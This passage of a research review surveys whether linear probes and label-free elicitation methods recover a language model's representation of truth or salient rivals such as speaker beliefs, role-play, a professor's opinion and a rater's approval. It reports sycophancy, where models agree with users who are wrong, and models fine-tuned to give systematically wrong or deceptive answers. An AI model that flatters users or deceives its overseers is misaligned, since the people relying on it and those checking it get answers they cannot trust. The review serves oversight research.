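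In practice the probe uses both features, in proportion to how strongly each shows up. Suppose "true" shifts the activations by +2 or −2 and the XOR shifts them by +1 or −1, with no noise. A probe that points from the average false statement to the average true one gives the two features weights of 2 and 1. A true statement in the training data scores 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. For a true statement with "not", the XOR part changes sign and the score is 4 − 1 = 3, which is still positive, so the probe classifies it correctly. If both features shifted the activations by 1, the score would be 1 − 1 = 0, and the probe couldn't tell true negated statements from false ones. If the XOR were the stronger feature, the probe would get every negated statement wrong.

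The score on new statements is thus the variance along the truth direction minus the variance along the XOR direction. A truth probe carries over only if truth is more salient, meaning it explains more variance than the XOR. This fits Marks's data, in which "not" and the speaker's name lined up with the first and third main axes of variation, while their XOR became visible only from the sixth axis on.

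The measurements by Poulis and colleagues provide a better test, although they made them for a different purpose. They compared a direction for truth with one for "true XOR 'not'", which gets affirmative statements right and negated ones backwards. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, the XOR direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the truth direction about 10%. Probes trained on affirmative statements at layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0 on negated ones, as expected if they followed the XOR direction. At layer 12 the two directions explained about 33% each. In the middle layers the truth direction became the stronger one, and the probes began to classify negated statements correctly.

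This is good evidence that when two concepts fit the labels equally well, a linear probe learns the one with more variance. The result may not hold for full fine-tuning, which can change the variances during training.

### Why some features are more salient than others

Marks wanted to know why the basic features should have more variance than their XORs. Shah thought this was unsurprising and gave two possible reasons. XORs might be a side effect of other computations, in which case they should get weaker as they combine more features. Or XORs might sometimes be useful, but less useful than the basic features, so training devotes less of the network to them, for example by giving them smaller weights.

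Marks replied that the XORs in the experiment didn't look useful at all, and that some XORs ought to be prominent, so the model would need some way to treat those differently from the useless ones. Shah answered that usefulness already distinguishes them, so the model doesn't need to track which features are basic. I find Shah's account simpler, but neither of them tested it.

Shah and Marks also disagreed about whether the problem was new. Shah saw it as an ordinary case of two features that happen to occur together in the training data. Marks pointed out that the usual remedy is to collect more varied data, but nobody can vary every combination of the features a model represents.

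Neither Marks nor Shah regarded "true according to Alice" as one of these strange features. Marks hoped there would be few enough features like it to deal with one by one. Shah thought it would be useful for a model to track what is true according to Alice. But on Shah's account, usefulness makes a feature salient. The reason probes can safely ignore "true XOR 'banana'" is therefore also a reason to expect models to represent speakers' beliefs prominently.

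### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it mentioned Bob, so that a speaker's answer could differ from the truth. For instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, and puts a city in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is above zero. They fine-tuned eight pretrained models on each of twelve sets of questions, producing 96 quirky models.

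They then trained probes only on prompts that mentioned Alice. On those prompts, "the correct answer" and "the answer the model will give" have identical labels, so a probe could fit the training data by learning either the intended concept or a rival. The labels can differ on Bob's prompts, so testing the probes there shows which concept they learned.

Most probes in the middle layers still gave the correct answer even when the model gave Bob's. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between Bob's answers and the truth. In a harder test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best type still recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79. For comparison, a probe fitted to Bob's labels scored 0.53 against the truth, and one fitted to correct labels on Alice's prompts scored 0.87.

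In later layers, the probes trained on the tied labels sometimes followed the model's output instead, even though the truth was still readable there. When Mallen and colleagues fitted a probe on Bob's prompts with correct labels, it recovered the truth from the final layer almost as well as on Alice's prompts (0.862 against 0.867). They suggest using the earliest layer where a probe's performance on the training distribution is close to its best at any layer. A researcher can find this layer without any labels for Bob.

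The success in the middle layers fits the salience explanation. A less encouraging possibility is that the model has not yet computed its output at that depth, so the method found truth because the rival concept was absent. The model also learned that rival only during a short fine-tuning run, whereas models learn about human mistakes throughout pretraining.

Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Bob's prompts with Bob's labels. On Alice's prompts, where the model gave correct answers, these probes mostly kept predicting Bob's answers, even though the truth was just as readable. This is closer to the situation of a company whose rater can be fooled, because the rival concept fitted the labels better than the truth did.

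### Playing a role

Bob was an artificial character, but models also have to play roles in ordinary conversations. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) finds that truth probes generalize well to short conversations that end in a lie but poorly to longer ones where the lie comes earlier.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that the direction can even reverse. They fitted a "factuality" direction to yes-or-no questions in Gemma 3 27B, then told the model that it was opposite day and it should give wrong answers. After a few exchanges, the wrong answers had moved to the factual side. They suspected that the direction represented "the answer I am supposed to give", so they refitted it with opposite-day examples.

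The new direction also reversed in other conversations, including one where the model claimed to be conscious and one where it talked about the spiritual power of chakras and described itself as a god. Only questions about the topic of the conversation reversed, while basic science questions stayed roughly where they were. When two models argued about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped back and forth with each speaker. Science fiction stories had much less effect, and so did the conversations when the model was small. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a similar result for short factual answers in Qwen2.5-7B, where a probe fitted at the first turn later tracked whichever answer the model kept after the user replied.

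Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, and probed it on false claims the figure would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible ether. Fine-tuning the model to play the character raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The model said it was the character 98% of the time, but it defended the false claims only 14% of the time when challenged on them.

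A probe for "the character would have believed this" was also almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe, but any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The small shift in the scores is better evidence that the model represented the character's beliefs separately from the truth.

One possible explanation for the conflict is that "you are Darwin" is an obvious pretence, like the science fiction stories, whereas a long conversation draws the model into a role without making the pretence explicit. The topics also differ. Even before any conversation, Gemma answered only 78% of the chakra questions and 86% of the consciousness questions correctly, so its representation of the answers may have been easier to overturn than Llama's knowledge of physics.

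Heavier training had larger effects in the study by Sturgeon and colleagues. A method designed to instil a character more deeply raised the truth probe's score for the character's false beliefs by 0.12, and the model defended 62% of them. They also trained a model on bad medical advice, which is known to make models malicious in unrelated ways. The probe's score for false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities then rose by 0.28, although the training had nothing to do with history. So fine-tuning can change a truth probe's readings for the worse, as it did here, or for the better, as in OpenAI's experiments, where training on weak labels made the truth easier to read.

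### What the user believes

"The user agrees" is probably the closest of these rivals to "the rater approves". Models often give in to a user who is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. It matters whether a model that gives in still represents the user's claim as false.

Ying and colleagues found that ordinary truth probes mostly can't detect when a model has changed its answer to agree with a user. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics) carried over well to the other four. But on science questions, the probes scored about 0.55 at distinguishing cases where the model had changed its answer to match a user who claimed to be an expert from cases where it had kept its answer. Ying and colleagues count the changed answers as lies, but some may not be, since it is often sensible to change your mind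 when someone with a PhD in mathematics disagrees with you about a hard maths question.

The probes did about as badly when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. In this test, a true statement counts as the lie because it isn't what the user asked for. A probe that detected only literal truth should therefore score close to 0, and one that detected only what the user expected should score close to 1. The probes scored near 0.55, which suggests they detected neither cleanly.

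A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on each of them, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence of a general truth direction. But true statements were also labeled as lies in its training data when the user had asked for falsehoods, so the probe can't be detecting literal truth. It may be detecting something closer to "the right thing to say in this situation", which is uncomfortably similar to a rater's approval.

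They could predict almost perfectly how well a probe would carry over from one dataset to another by comparing the two datasets' probes with a measure that gives more weight to directions with more variance. This measure explained 98% of the variation in the scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle between the probes. The weighted measure is just the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the new data, so the result is a little less remarkable than it sounds. Still, it is a good reason not to infer much from the angle between two probes alone.

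*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues that models register a user's mistake even when they agree with it. The evidence comes from attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in the text. In twelve open models, many of the heads that respond most to a false statement on its own also respond most to a user's false claim. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same. Switching off the shared heads in that model made it agree with false claims 81% of the time, up from 28%, but barely changed its accuracy at judging facts. A probe trained on one task scored 0.83 on the other.

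Agreement with a user's opinions on questions that have no factual answer involved many of the same heads but a nearly perpendicular direction. This is some evidence that models represent "the user is factually right" separately from "I agree with the user".

The 0.83 and the 0.55 are hard to reconcile, but the two studies measured activations at different moments. Pandey measured them at the end of the prompt, before the model answered, and compared cases where the user was right with cases where the user was wrong. Ying and colleagues measured them during the answer, and compared answers the model had changed with answers it had kept. A model could represent the user's claim as false while reading it, but do so less clearly while repeating it. Pandey's questions were also trivia, where a user's claim is less likely to change what the model represents as true.

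They also seem to disagree about the effects of training. Pandey trained two models to be less sycophantic, which cut the behaviour by 93% in one and 46% in the other but hardly changed how well the probes carried over. Ying and colleagues compared pretrained models with their chat versions and found a clear difference. In the pretrained version of the 70B Llama, truth probes scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers, compared with 0.62 in the chat version. Both results could be right, because this comparison covers everything developers do to turn a pretrained model into a chatbot, whereas Pandey added one short step at the end. The salience explanation is about pretrained models, so 0.74 is the more relevant score, but a probe with that score still ranks about one pair in four the wrong way round.

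## Drawing out concepts without labels, with and without a planted rival

Most of the probes in the previous section learned from correct labels, so the researchers had already chosen which concept to look for. A method without labels tests the salience explanation more sharply, because there are no labels to favor one concept over another. If the method still finds truth, either truth was the easiest concept to find or some other constraint, such as logical consistency, ruled out the alternatives. Researchers can then plant a rival concept in the data and see whether the method switches to it.

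### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, the best-known label-free method. The researcher first writes out each yes-or-no question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for each text. One text is true and the other false, but the researcher doesn't need to know which.

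A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise, on average over all the pairs,

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always output 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the second term penalises a lack of confidence. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both texts, the loss is 0.25, and if it gives 0.9 to both, the loss is 1.45.

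A probe could also score well by detecting only whether the text ends in "Yes". To prevent this, the method subtracts the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and does the same for the "No" texts. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that this removes the most salient difference between the two halves of a pair. The method therefore implicitly assumes that truth is the second most salient difference.

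Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for probes trained on correct labels. The researchers decided which end of the direction meant "true" by picking whichever choice scored higher on the test questions.

They also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with wrongly answered questions. This hardly affected most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while its probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Starting the prompt with correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the extra text may have caused the drop, rather than the wrong answers. The result is therefore not clear evidence that the probe read the model's knowledge independently of its output.

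Burns and colleagues gave two reasons for calling truth a salient feature of these models. The search often worked with only a few pairs, and sometimes with one. A simpler method that doesn't use consistency scored 70.1%, almost as much as the full search. It takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the axis along which these differences vary most.

This is limited evidence of prominence. Both halves of a pair contain the same question, so taking the difference cancels much of what they share, such as topic and writing style. Truth then only has to stand out from whatever else changes between the "Yes" and "No" versions, which probably isn't much in most of these datasets.

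### Every yes-or-no property has a perfect probe

The original argument for the method was that few features other than truth would be consistent under negation. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss doesn't capture this idea. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether the question contains the letter k, a probe can give 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when the question has the property, and do the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1, and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero. A second theorem shows that for any probe and any other way of sorting the questions, there is a probe that sorts them that way with exactly the same loss.

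The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a linear probe could express them. A linear probe can only use what the model represents in a suitable form, so it probably can't detect most properties. Among those it can detect, however, the loss does not favour truth. If the method finds truth, something other than the loss must favour it, such as its prominence in the activations.

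### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Each pair was the same review labelled once as positive and once as negative. Three label-free methods (contrast-consistent search, the main-axis method and a clustering method) classified the reviews well. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. The main-axis and clustering methods sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and so did contrast-consistent search from many of its random starting points.

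Probes trained on correct labels still worked well, so the model represented whether the review was positive, but the planted word was more prominent.

It's not obvious how a probe for "Banana" could get a low loss. The word appears in both halves of a pair, so a probe that just detected it would give both the same probability. A discussion under a post by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues about the paper resolved this.

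| Added word | Label in the text | Simple "Banana" detector | Probe that fits the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | Positive | 1 | 1 |
| Banana | Negative | 1 | 0 |
| Shed | Positive | 0 | 0 |
| Shed | Negative | 0 | 1 |

The probe in the last column combines the added word with the label, using the exclusive-or from the previous section. The subtraction step removes the simple difference between "positive" and "negative" but keeps this combination. The experiment therefore works only because the model represents the combination along a separate direction.

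In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and gave a randomly chosen opinion as hers for each review. The label-free methods then predicted her opinion accurately but did badly on the reviews themselves. Another model, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

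The researchers note that the probe may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the label at the end of the text. That would make the method look as if it had found her belief instead of the truth, without requiring the model to represent what she believes.

A third experiment avoided this problem by never stating Alice's opinion on the question. The prompt showed her sorting texts by topic and getting them right, except for texts about companies, which she mislabeled because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search gave the wrong answer Alice would give. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting point. The main-axis and clustering methods mostly stayed accurate. So a character's implied view can be prominent enough for some probes to find it instead of the truth, though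 in this case they didn't do so reliably.

On the TruthfulQA misconceptions test, the methods did poorly with a plain prompt and better with one that asked for literal answers. Farquhar and colleagues object that a method that detects knowledge shouldn't depend on the wording of the prompt. The salience explanation makes this result less surprising, because an instruction to be literal could make truth more salient. But if so, the salience of truth in a model varies with the prompt, and a researcher without labels can't check which prompt has raised it enough.

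### The search for beliefs that nobody planted

In each of these experiments, the researchers had written the rival into the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues also tried to find other people's mistaken beliefs without doing this, but the attempt, mentioned in the second section, was inconclusive. They wrote a dataset of statements that implied a political stance associated with such beliefs and looked for probes that followed the beliefs, but most of the probes were inaccurate.

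The researchers list several possible reasons. The model may have been too weak to detect the pattern, or their code may have had a bug. The probes also failed to generalize from the training statements to the statements used to interpret the probes, which may explain the whole result. Or the hypothesis may be wrong.

This gap matters for the rater who can be fooled, because the model would have to supply that rater's opinions itself. The DeepMind experiments show only that label-free methods follow an opinion stated or described in the prompt.

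### Labels that predict one another

Contrast-consistent search looks for consistency within each pair. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the paper with the sun poems, looks for coherence across a whole dataset. Its method, internal coherence maximization, searches for the set of labels with the highest score, where

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

The method computes mutual predictability by hiding each label in turn, showing the pretrained model all the other examples with their labels, and adding up the log probabilities that the model gives to the hidden labels. A contradiction is a pair of labels that can't both be right, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". The number α, usually between 20 and 50, sets the balance between mutual predictability and contradictions.

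There are far too many possible sets of labels to check them all, so the method builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks an example and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the current labels.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent ways of labelling the two examples and keeps the one with the highest score.
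4. It accepts the change if the overall score has gone up. If the score has gone down, it accepts the change only with some probability, which is lower for larger drops and shrinks as the search goes on.

The search can return to examples it has already labelled and correct early mistakes. After it finishes, the researchers fine-tune the model on the labels or put them in a prompt.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* illustrates the score with four claims. The first two are that lying is more harmless than honesty and that honesty is more harmless than lying. The other two make the same opposing comparisons between cheating on software tests and writing correct code. There are four ways to label the claims without contradiction. Approving honesty and correct code scores well because a model given one of these labels can predict the other. Approving lying and cheating is also a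 coherent pattern, but the model assigns it a lower probability because the claims are about what is harmless.

The method uses no labels, but every prompt includes a description of the task, which gives the model some of the information that labels would otherwise provide. The method failed on the sun poems because the description contained no hint of the sun.

### Matching the true labels

The researchers applied the method to pretrained Llama models, with 8 billion parameters for the maths problems (GSM8K) and 70 billion for the other tasks. In the Alpaca task, the model has to judge which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless, and in the author gender task, which of two blog posts a man wrote.

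| Task | Dataset's own labels | Internal coherence maximization | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Author gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | Not tested |

On Alpaca, the training labels came from single raters, while the test labels came from a majority vote of four. The model's own labels evidently matched the majority vote better than a single rater's did. That is impressive, but the test labels still measure human approval, so the result doesn't show whether the method would pick out truth rather than approval.

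Author gender is more useful for that question because people are bad at guessing it. Five annotators were right only about 60% of the time. If the method had drawn out what a person would guess, it should have scored nearer 60% than 80%. At least on this task, the author's actual gender seems to have been easier to draw out than people's often mistaken guesses about it. The researchers didn't check whether the model also represented those guesses.

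The researchers also made a second set of labels with the same accuracy as the method's own, but with the errors in random places. Prompts containing these labels worked worse than prompts containing the method's labels. In the OpenAI experiments, by contrast, random errors did less harm than a supervisor's systematic ones. The results probably differ because the model would have made the method's errors anyway, so copying them does little harm, whereas a weak supervisor's errors are new to the student.

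They also used a variant of the method to train a reward model for Claude Sonnet 4 from 5,000 unlabelled comparisons, then trained a chat assistant to score well with it. On average, the assistant did about as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. The judge was another reward model, a production version based on Claude Opus 4, so this comparison also measures a judge's approval. When the researchers tested the reward models directly, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average.

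Wen, Ankner and colleagues' shorter account of the work, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, says the method still needs people to describe the task, because it gives limited control over how the resulting model behaves.

### How much the method itself contributes

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried to find out which parts of the method matter. They measured how much each simpler technique closed the gap between asking the pretrained model directly and prompting it with many correctly labelled examples.

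Prompts with randomly labelled examples closed 53–93% of the gap, depending on the dataset. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model within one percentage point of its accuracy with true labels. These prompts show the model what the examples look like and what kind of answer to give, but their labels contain no information about which concept is right. So on these tasks, most of the apparent benefit of true labels came from demonstrating the format, and the model already had the concept.

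Bootstrapping closed most of the remaining gap. In bootstrapping, the model labels some examples, those labels go into the next prompt, and the process repeats. Combined with a rule against contradictory labels, it closed 83–100% of the gap for prompting and 91–99% of the corresponding gap for fine-tuning. This combination doesn't calculate mutual predictability, though bootstrapping may increase it indirectly.

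These results used about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, fine-tuning on true labels gained roughly another ten percentage points, while the simple methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues think the larger training runs taught the models something new. They didn't test internal coherence maximization at this size. The result fits a modest version of the salience explanation, in which a model's own concepts account for much of its performance but true labels can still improve it.

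They also found problems with the original results. On TruthfulQA, the rule against contradictions used the true labels to decide which answers to a question had to share a label. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all answers to one question about European cities and have the same true label. If the model correctly marks one of them as wrong, the rule makes it mark the others as wrong too, so the 90.9% result is not fully label-free. A stray space at the end of the prompts probably also lowered the accuracy of directly prompted models, which made the method's gains look larger.

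When they ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. On author gender, it reached about 65% before falling to around 60%. They had confirmed the settings with the original researchers, and others reported similar problems. One of the original researchers had earlier reproduced the findings on a different model with separate code, so the method sometimes works but seems fragile.

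The author gender result holds in a weaker form. Bootstrapping reached about 78% accuracy, the same as prompts with true labels, but asking the model directly already gave about 75%, well above human annotators.

### When the most coherent answers are true

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the pretrained model gives to the whole set together. Internal coherence maximization, bootstrapping and some forms of debate between copies of a model all approximately maximise this quantity.

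In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and the other 70% split evenly between four combinations without mayonnaise, such as mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers (35% against 30%), and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries. But each of the four combinations has a probability of only 17.5%, so the most coherent pair of answers is mayonnaise on both.

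Answers that follow a regular pattern can therefore be chosen over answers that are individually more likely. This favors correct answers when the facts connect them and people's mistakes are unrelated. It would work against correct answers if a rater's mistakes all came from one habit, such as trusting confident prose, because each mistake would make the others easier to predict.

In one encouraging experiment, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest solutions to hard maths problems and wrong solutions meant to convince. A very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it judged solutions one at a time. But honest solutions to related problems helped the model predict one another more than deceptive solutions did, and a score based on this separated the two kinds much better. The deceptive solutions probably had little in common beyond being wrong,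 though, so this is an easier case than a rater with consistent tastes would be.

They also prove a lower bound on accuracy, which is higher when the pretrained model gives more probability to the correct set of answers. But the theorem assumes some correct labels are available. For methods with no labels, they offer only a conjecture and an informal argument. In their experiments with a small Llama model, optimizing too strongly for coherence sometimes made the answers collapse into a narrow pattern that was coherent but inaccurate. They reduced the problem by drawing half of the new answers from the original prompt.

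### A professor's opinion and other distractions

The usual benchmarks seldom contain anything more salient than the right answer, but Canavan and colleagues built datasets that do. To test salience, they compared several prompting methods against several kinds of linear probe, using the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B.

In the first test, each GSM8K problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the model had to judge which was better. The researchers then picked one of the two solutions at random and marked it in one of three ways. They added a line in which an unsure user reports a professor's answer that agrees with that solution, gave the solution extra punctuation, or changed its tense.

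| Added feature | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| Professor's agreement | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation | Within 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Within 2 points |

Of the three, the professor's opinion is the most similar to a rater's approval, and it caused the largest drop. But in ordinary text, a professor's answer to a maths problem is good evidence of the right answer, and the model can't tell from the prompt that this professor is right only half the time. Some of the drop may come from the model making a sensible inference rather than switching to a different concept. The same applies to Alice the expert.

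The other two datasets needed no planted feature. LIAR contains political statements from a fact-checking website, with uncorrelated labels for whether each statement is correct and whether it is left-wing. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers agreed more with the political labels than with the factual ones. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, almost every method's answers still agreed more with the political labels.

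The same thing happened with comments from news sites. Most methods followed toxicity about as much as sexual explicitness, or more, even when the prompt was only about sexual explicitness. This failure is worse than the one with the sun poems because here the intended concept was in the prompt.

Each dataset had an exception. On the political statements, only ensembles of many probes followed the facts more than the politics, and on the news comments, only bootstrapped prompting wasn't skewed toward toxicity. Since different methods succeeded on different data, someone without correct labels wouldn't know which to trust.

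The ensembles combined up to 256 directions, either random ones or the main axes of variation in the activations. Using many directions was meant to include the truth even if it wasn't the most prominent one. One version flipped any direction that mostly disagreed with the rest. Another gave more weight to directions that did well on an easy, correctly labeled dataset of comparisons between two numbers. The ensembles helped on some datasets but not others, and so did training a single probe on easy labels and consistency together.

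In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) didn't test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, either of which might do better because it can change the model's representations. The 8B model is also small, but a larger model doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. In a separate test, they used the 70B version to judge both maths solutions and political opinions that have no right answer, hoping for confident answers on the maths and uncertain ones on the opinions. None of the label-free or easy-to-hard methods achieved this, and bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

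### Measuring salience before the method fails

Canavan and colleagues saw that the methods followed the professor more than the punctuation, and hypothesized that the professor was more salient. They did not measure salience separately, so the only evidence that a feature is salient is that the methods followed it, which makes the explanation somewhat circular.

The political result has other possible explanations. An 8B model may not encode whether many of the statements are true, in which case even a perfect method would find little to elicit. Or the model's representation of truth may itself lean towards one side. Even a probe trained only on number comparisons followed political leaning. If the model represents left-wing statements as more likely to be true, the intended concept is biased, and there may be no separate rival that outcompetes it.

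Two of the group's attempts to fix the professor problem also fit poorly with the idea that salience is just variance. They rescaled the probes in an ensemble to have equal variance, so that the most prominent directions wouldn't dominate, but this reduced accuracy. They also tried the method from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, which groups similar pairs and normalises each group separately to remove distractors, but it made no appreciable difference.

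*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) provides the best independent measurement. Schouten and Bloem removed each term of the contrast-consistent loss in turn, using Llama-2-7B and five datasets on which the method works well. Accuracy stayed between 81% and 100% without the consistency term, but fell to between 60% and 70% without the confidence term. They showed that the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. The method therefore finds truth largely because truth is prominent, as the DeepMind critique suggested.

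But consistency does help. On activations taken at the full stop after statements about cities, the main-axis method scored 51%, while contrast-consistent search scored 98%. The largest differences between the two halves of a pair evidently had little to do with truth, so the main-axis method, which uses only variance, picked out the wrong direction.

Schouten and Bloem therefore propose instead to measure, for each direction, how strongly the two halves of a pair fall on opposite sides of the average. This needs no labels and ranks all the directions at once. If one direction scores far higher than the rest, the dataset isolates a single feature. On datasets where several directions scored similarly, the results of contrast-consistent search depended much more on its random starting point.

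One of these datasets was COPA, where the task is to pick the more plausible cause or effect of an event. Contrast-consistent search usually did little better than guessing on it. The researchers looked at the examples that scored highest and lowest along the top-ranked direction, and found that this direction seemed to track whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. After "The host served dinner to his guests", for instance, it separated the answer that the guests went hungry from the answer that they were gracious. The second-ranked direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy.

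No one had planted sentiment in COPA, and the ranking didn't depend on which concept the search later found. The model represented the right answer fairly well, but a method without labels missed it because a rival concept was more prominent. The evidence that this rival is sentiment comes from reading examples, not from a test with sentiment labels, and the result covers only one dataset and one small model. A similar ranking for the professor's opinion or the political statements would show whether the same thing happened there.

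## Experiments that vary which concept is easier to learn

One way to avoid the circularity in Canavan and colleagues' explanation is to measure how easily a model learns each of two concepts, then train it on labels that fit both. A better test is to make one concept easier or harder to learn and see whether the outcome changes.

### Predicting which concept a model will adopt

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) took the first approach with early language models such as BERT. Other researchers had fine-tuned BERT to classify whether one sentence follows from another. The fine-tuned model predicted that "the judge followed the lawyer" follows from "the lawyer followed the judge", apparently because the two sentences contain the same words. Yet probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy. The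 training labels also favoured using this information over relying on word overlap, since about 10% of the examples with overlapping words contradicted the overlap rule.

Lovering and colleagues hypothesized that the outcome depends on how much evidence the labels contain against the rival concept, and on how easily the model can extract each concept. They measured extractability as the number of bits needed to send someone the labels for a concept in batches, when the recipient already has the sentences. After each batch, the sender and recipient both train the pretrained model on all the labels sent so far. The sender uses the model's predictions to compress the next batch, and the recipient uses them to decode it. A concept that the model learns from a few examples takes few bits to send. The ratio of the rival's bits to the intended concept's bits is above 1 when the intended concept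 is easier to extract.

Fine-tuning can change all the model's parameters, so this measures how easily the model learns a concept, which is not quite the same as how well a linear probe can decode it.

The first experiment trained a small network to classify lists of ten numbers. The competing concept was always "the list contains a 2", which took about 400 bits to send. When the intended concept was "the list contains a 1", which took about 300 bits, the network learned it perfectly once 0.1% of the training examples contained a 2 without a 1. When the intended concept was "the first number equals the last", which took about 398,000 bits, the network kept relying on the presence of a 2 even when a large share of the examples contradicted that rule.

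The main experiments used 20 pairs of grammatical concepts, each made up of an intended concept and a rival. In one pair, the intended concept is whether a negation governs the word "ever", and the rival is whether the sentence contains a negation at all. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" has both and is good English, while "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" has only the rival and is not. For each pair, the researchers raised the share of examples that contradicted the rival from 0% to 50%, and recorded the smallest share at which the model became nearly perfect.

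The easier the intended concept was relative to its rival, the less evidence the model needed. The rank correlation between this relative ease and the evidence needed was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. It was weakest, at −0.50, for GPT-2, which is the closest of these models to today's chatbots. When the intended concept was easier, T5 learned it even if the rival fitted every training label equally well. This directly supports the claim that training picks out the most prominent concept that fits the labels.

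The study has some weaknesses. The 20 pairs come from only three rules of grammar. The ratio and the outcome also both depend on how quickly the same model learns, so we would expect some correlation between them. Lovering and colleagues also say that because they didn't change extractability, they haven't shown that it causes the outcome.

The labels in these experiments also never favoured the rival concept. Those from the rater in the first section do, because "the rater approves" predicts all of them and "true" gets 5% wrong. A model could still learn "true", since the models in these experiments often preferred an easy concept that got some labels wrong to a harder one that got them all right. But "true" would have to be much easier to learn. In the number-list experiments, models still preferred a concept about a thousand times easier to learn than its competitor despite a lot of contrary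 evidence, but when the two were about equally easy, they rejected the concept once 0.1% of the examples contradicted it.

### Changing the model but not the labels

*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) pretrained versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on between 1 million and 1 billion words, then fine-tuned them on labels that fitted both a grammatical feature and a superficial one. The models learned to represent grammatical features fairly early, but needed far more text before they relied on those features over superficial ones. So a model can represent the intended concept long before the concept is salient enough to determine how the model generalizes. But more pretraining also changes many other things about a model, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of salience.

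*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) put the ambiguous examples in a prompt and compared GPT-3 with an instruction-tuned version, which had been fine-tuned on examples of following instructions. When the labels fitted both the sentiment of a sentence and a trivial feature, such as its length or the presence of the word "food", both models followed sentiment. On two text-comparison tasks, GPT-3 tended to follow shallow features such as shared words, while the instruction-tuned version tended to follow meaning. This difference may just reflect similar tasks in the instruction-tuning data.

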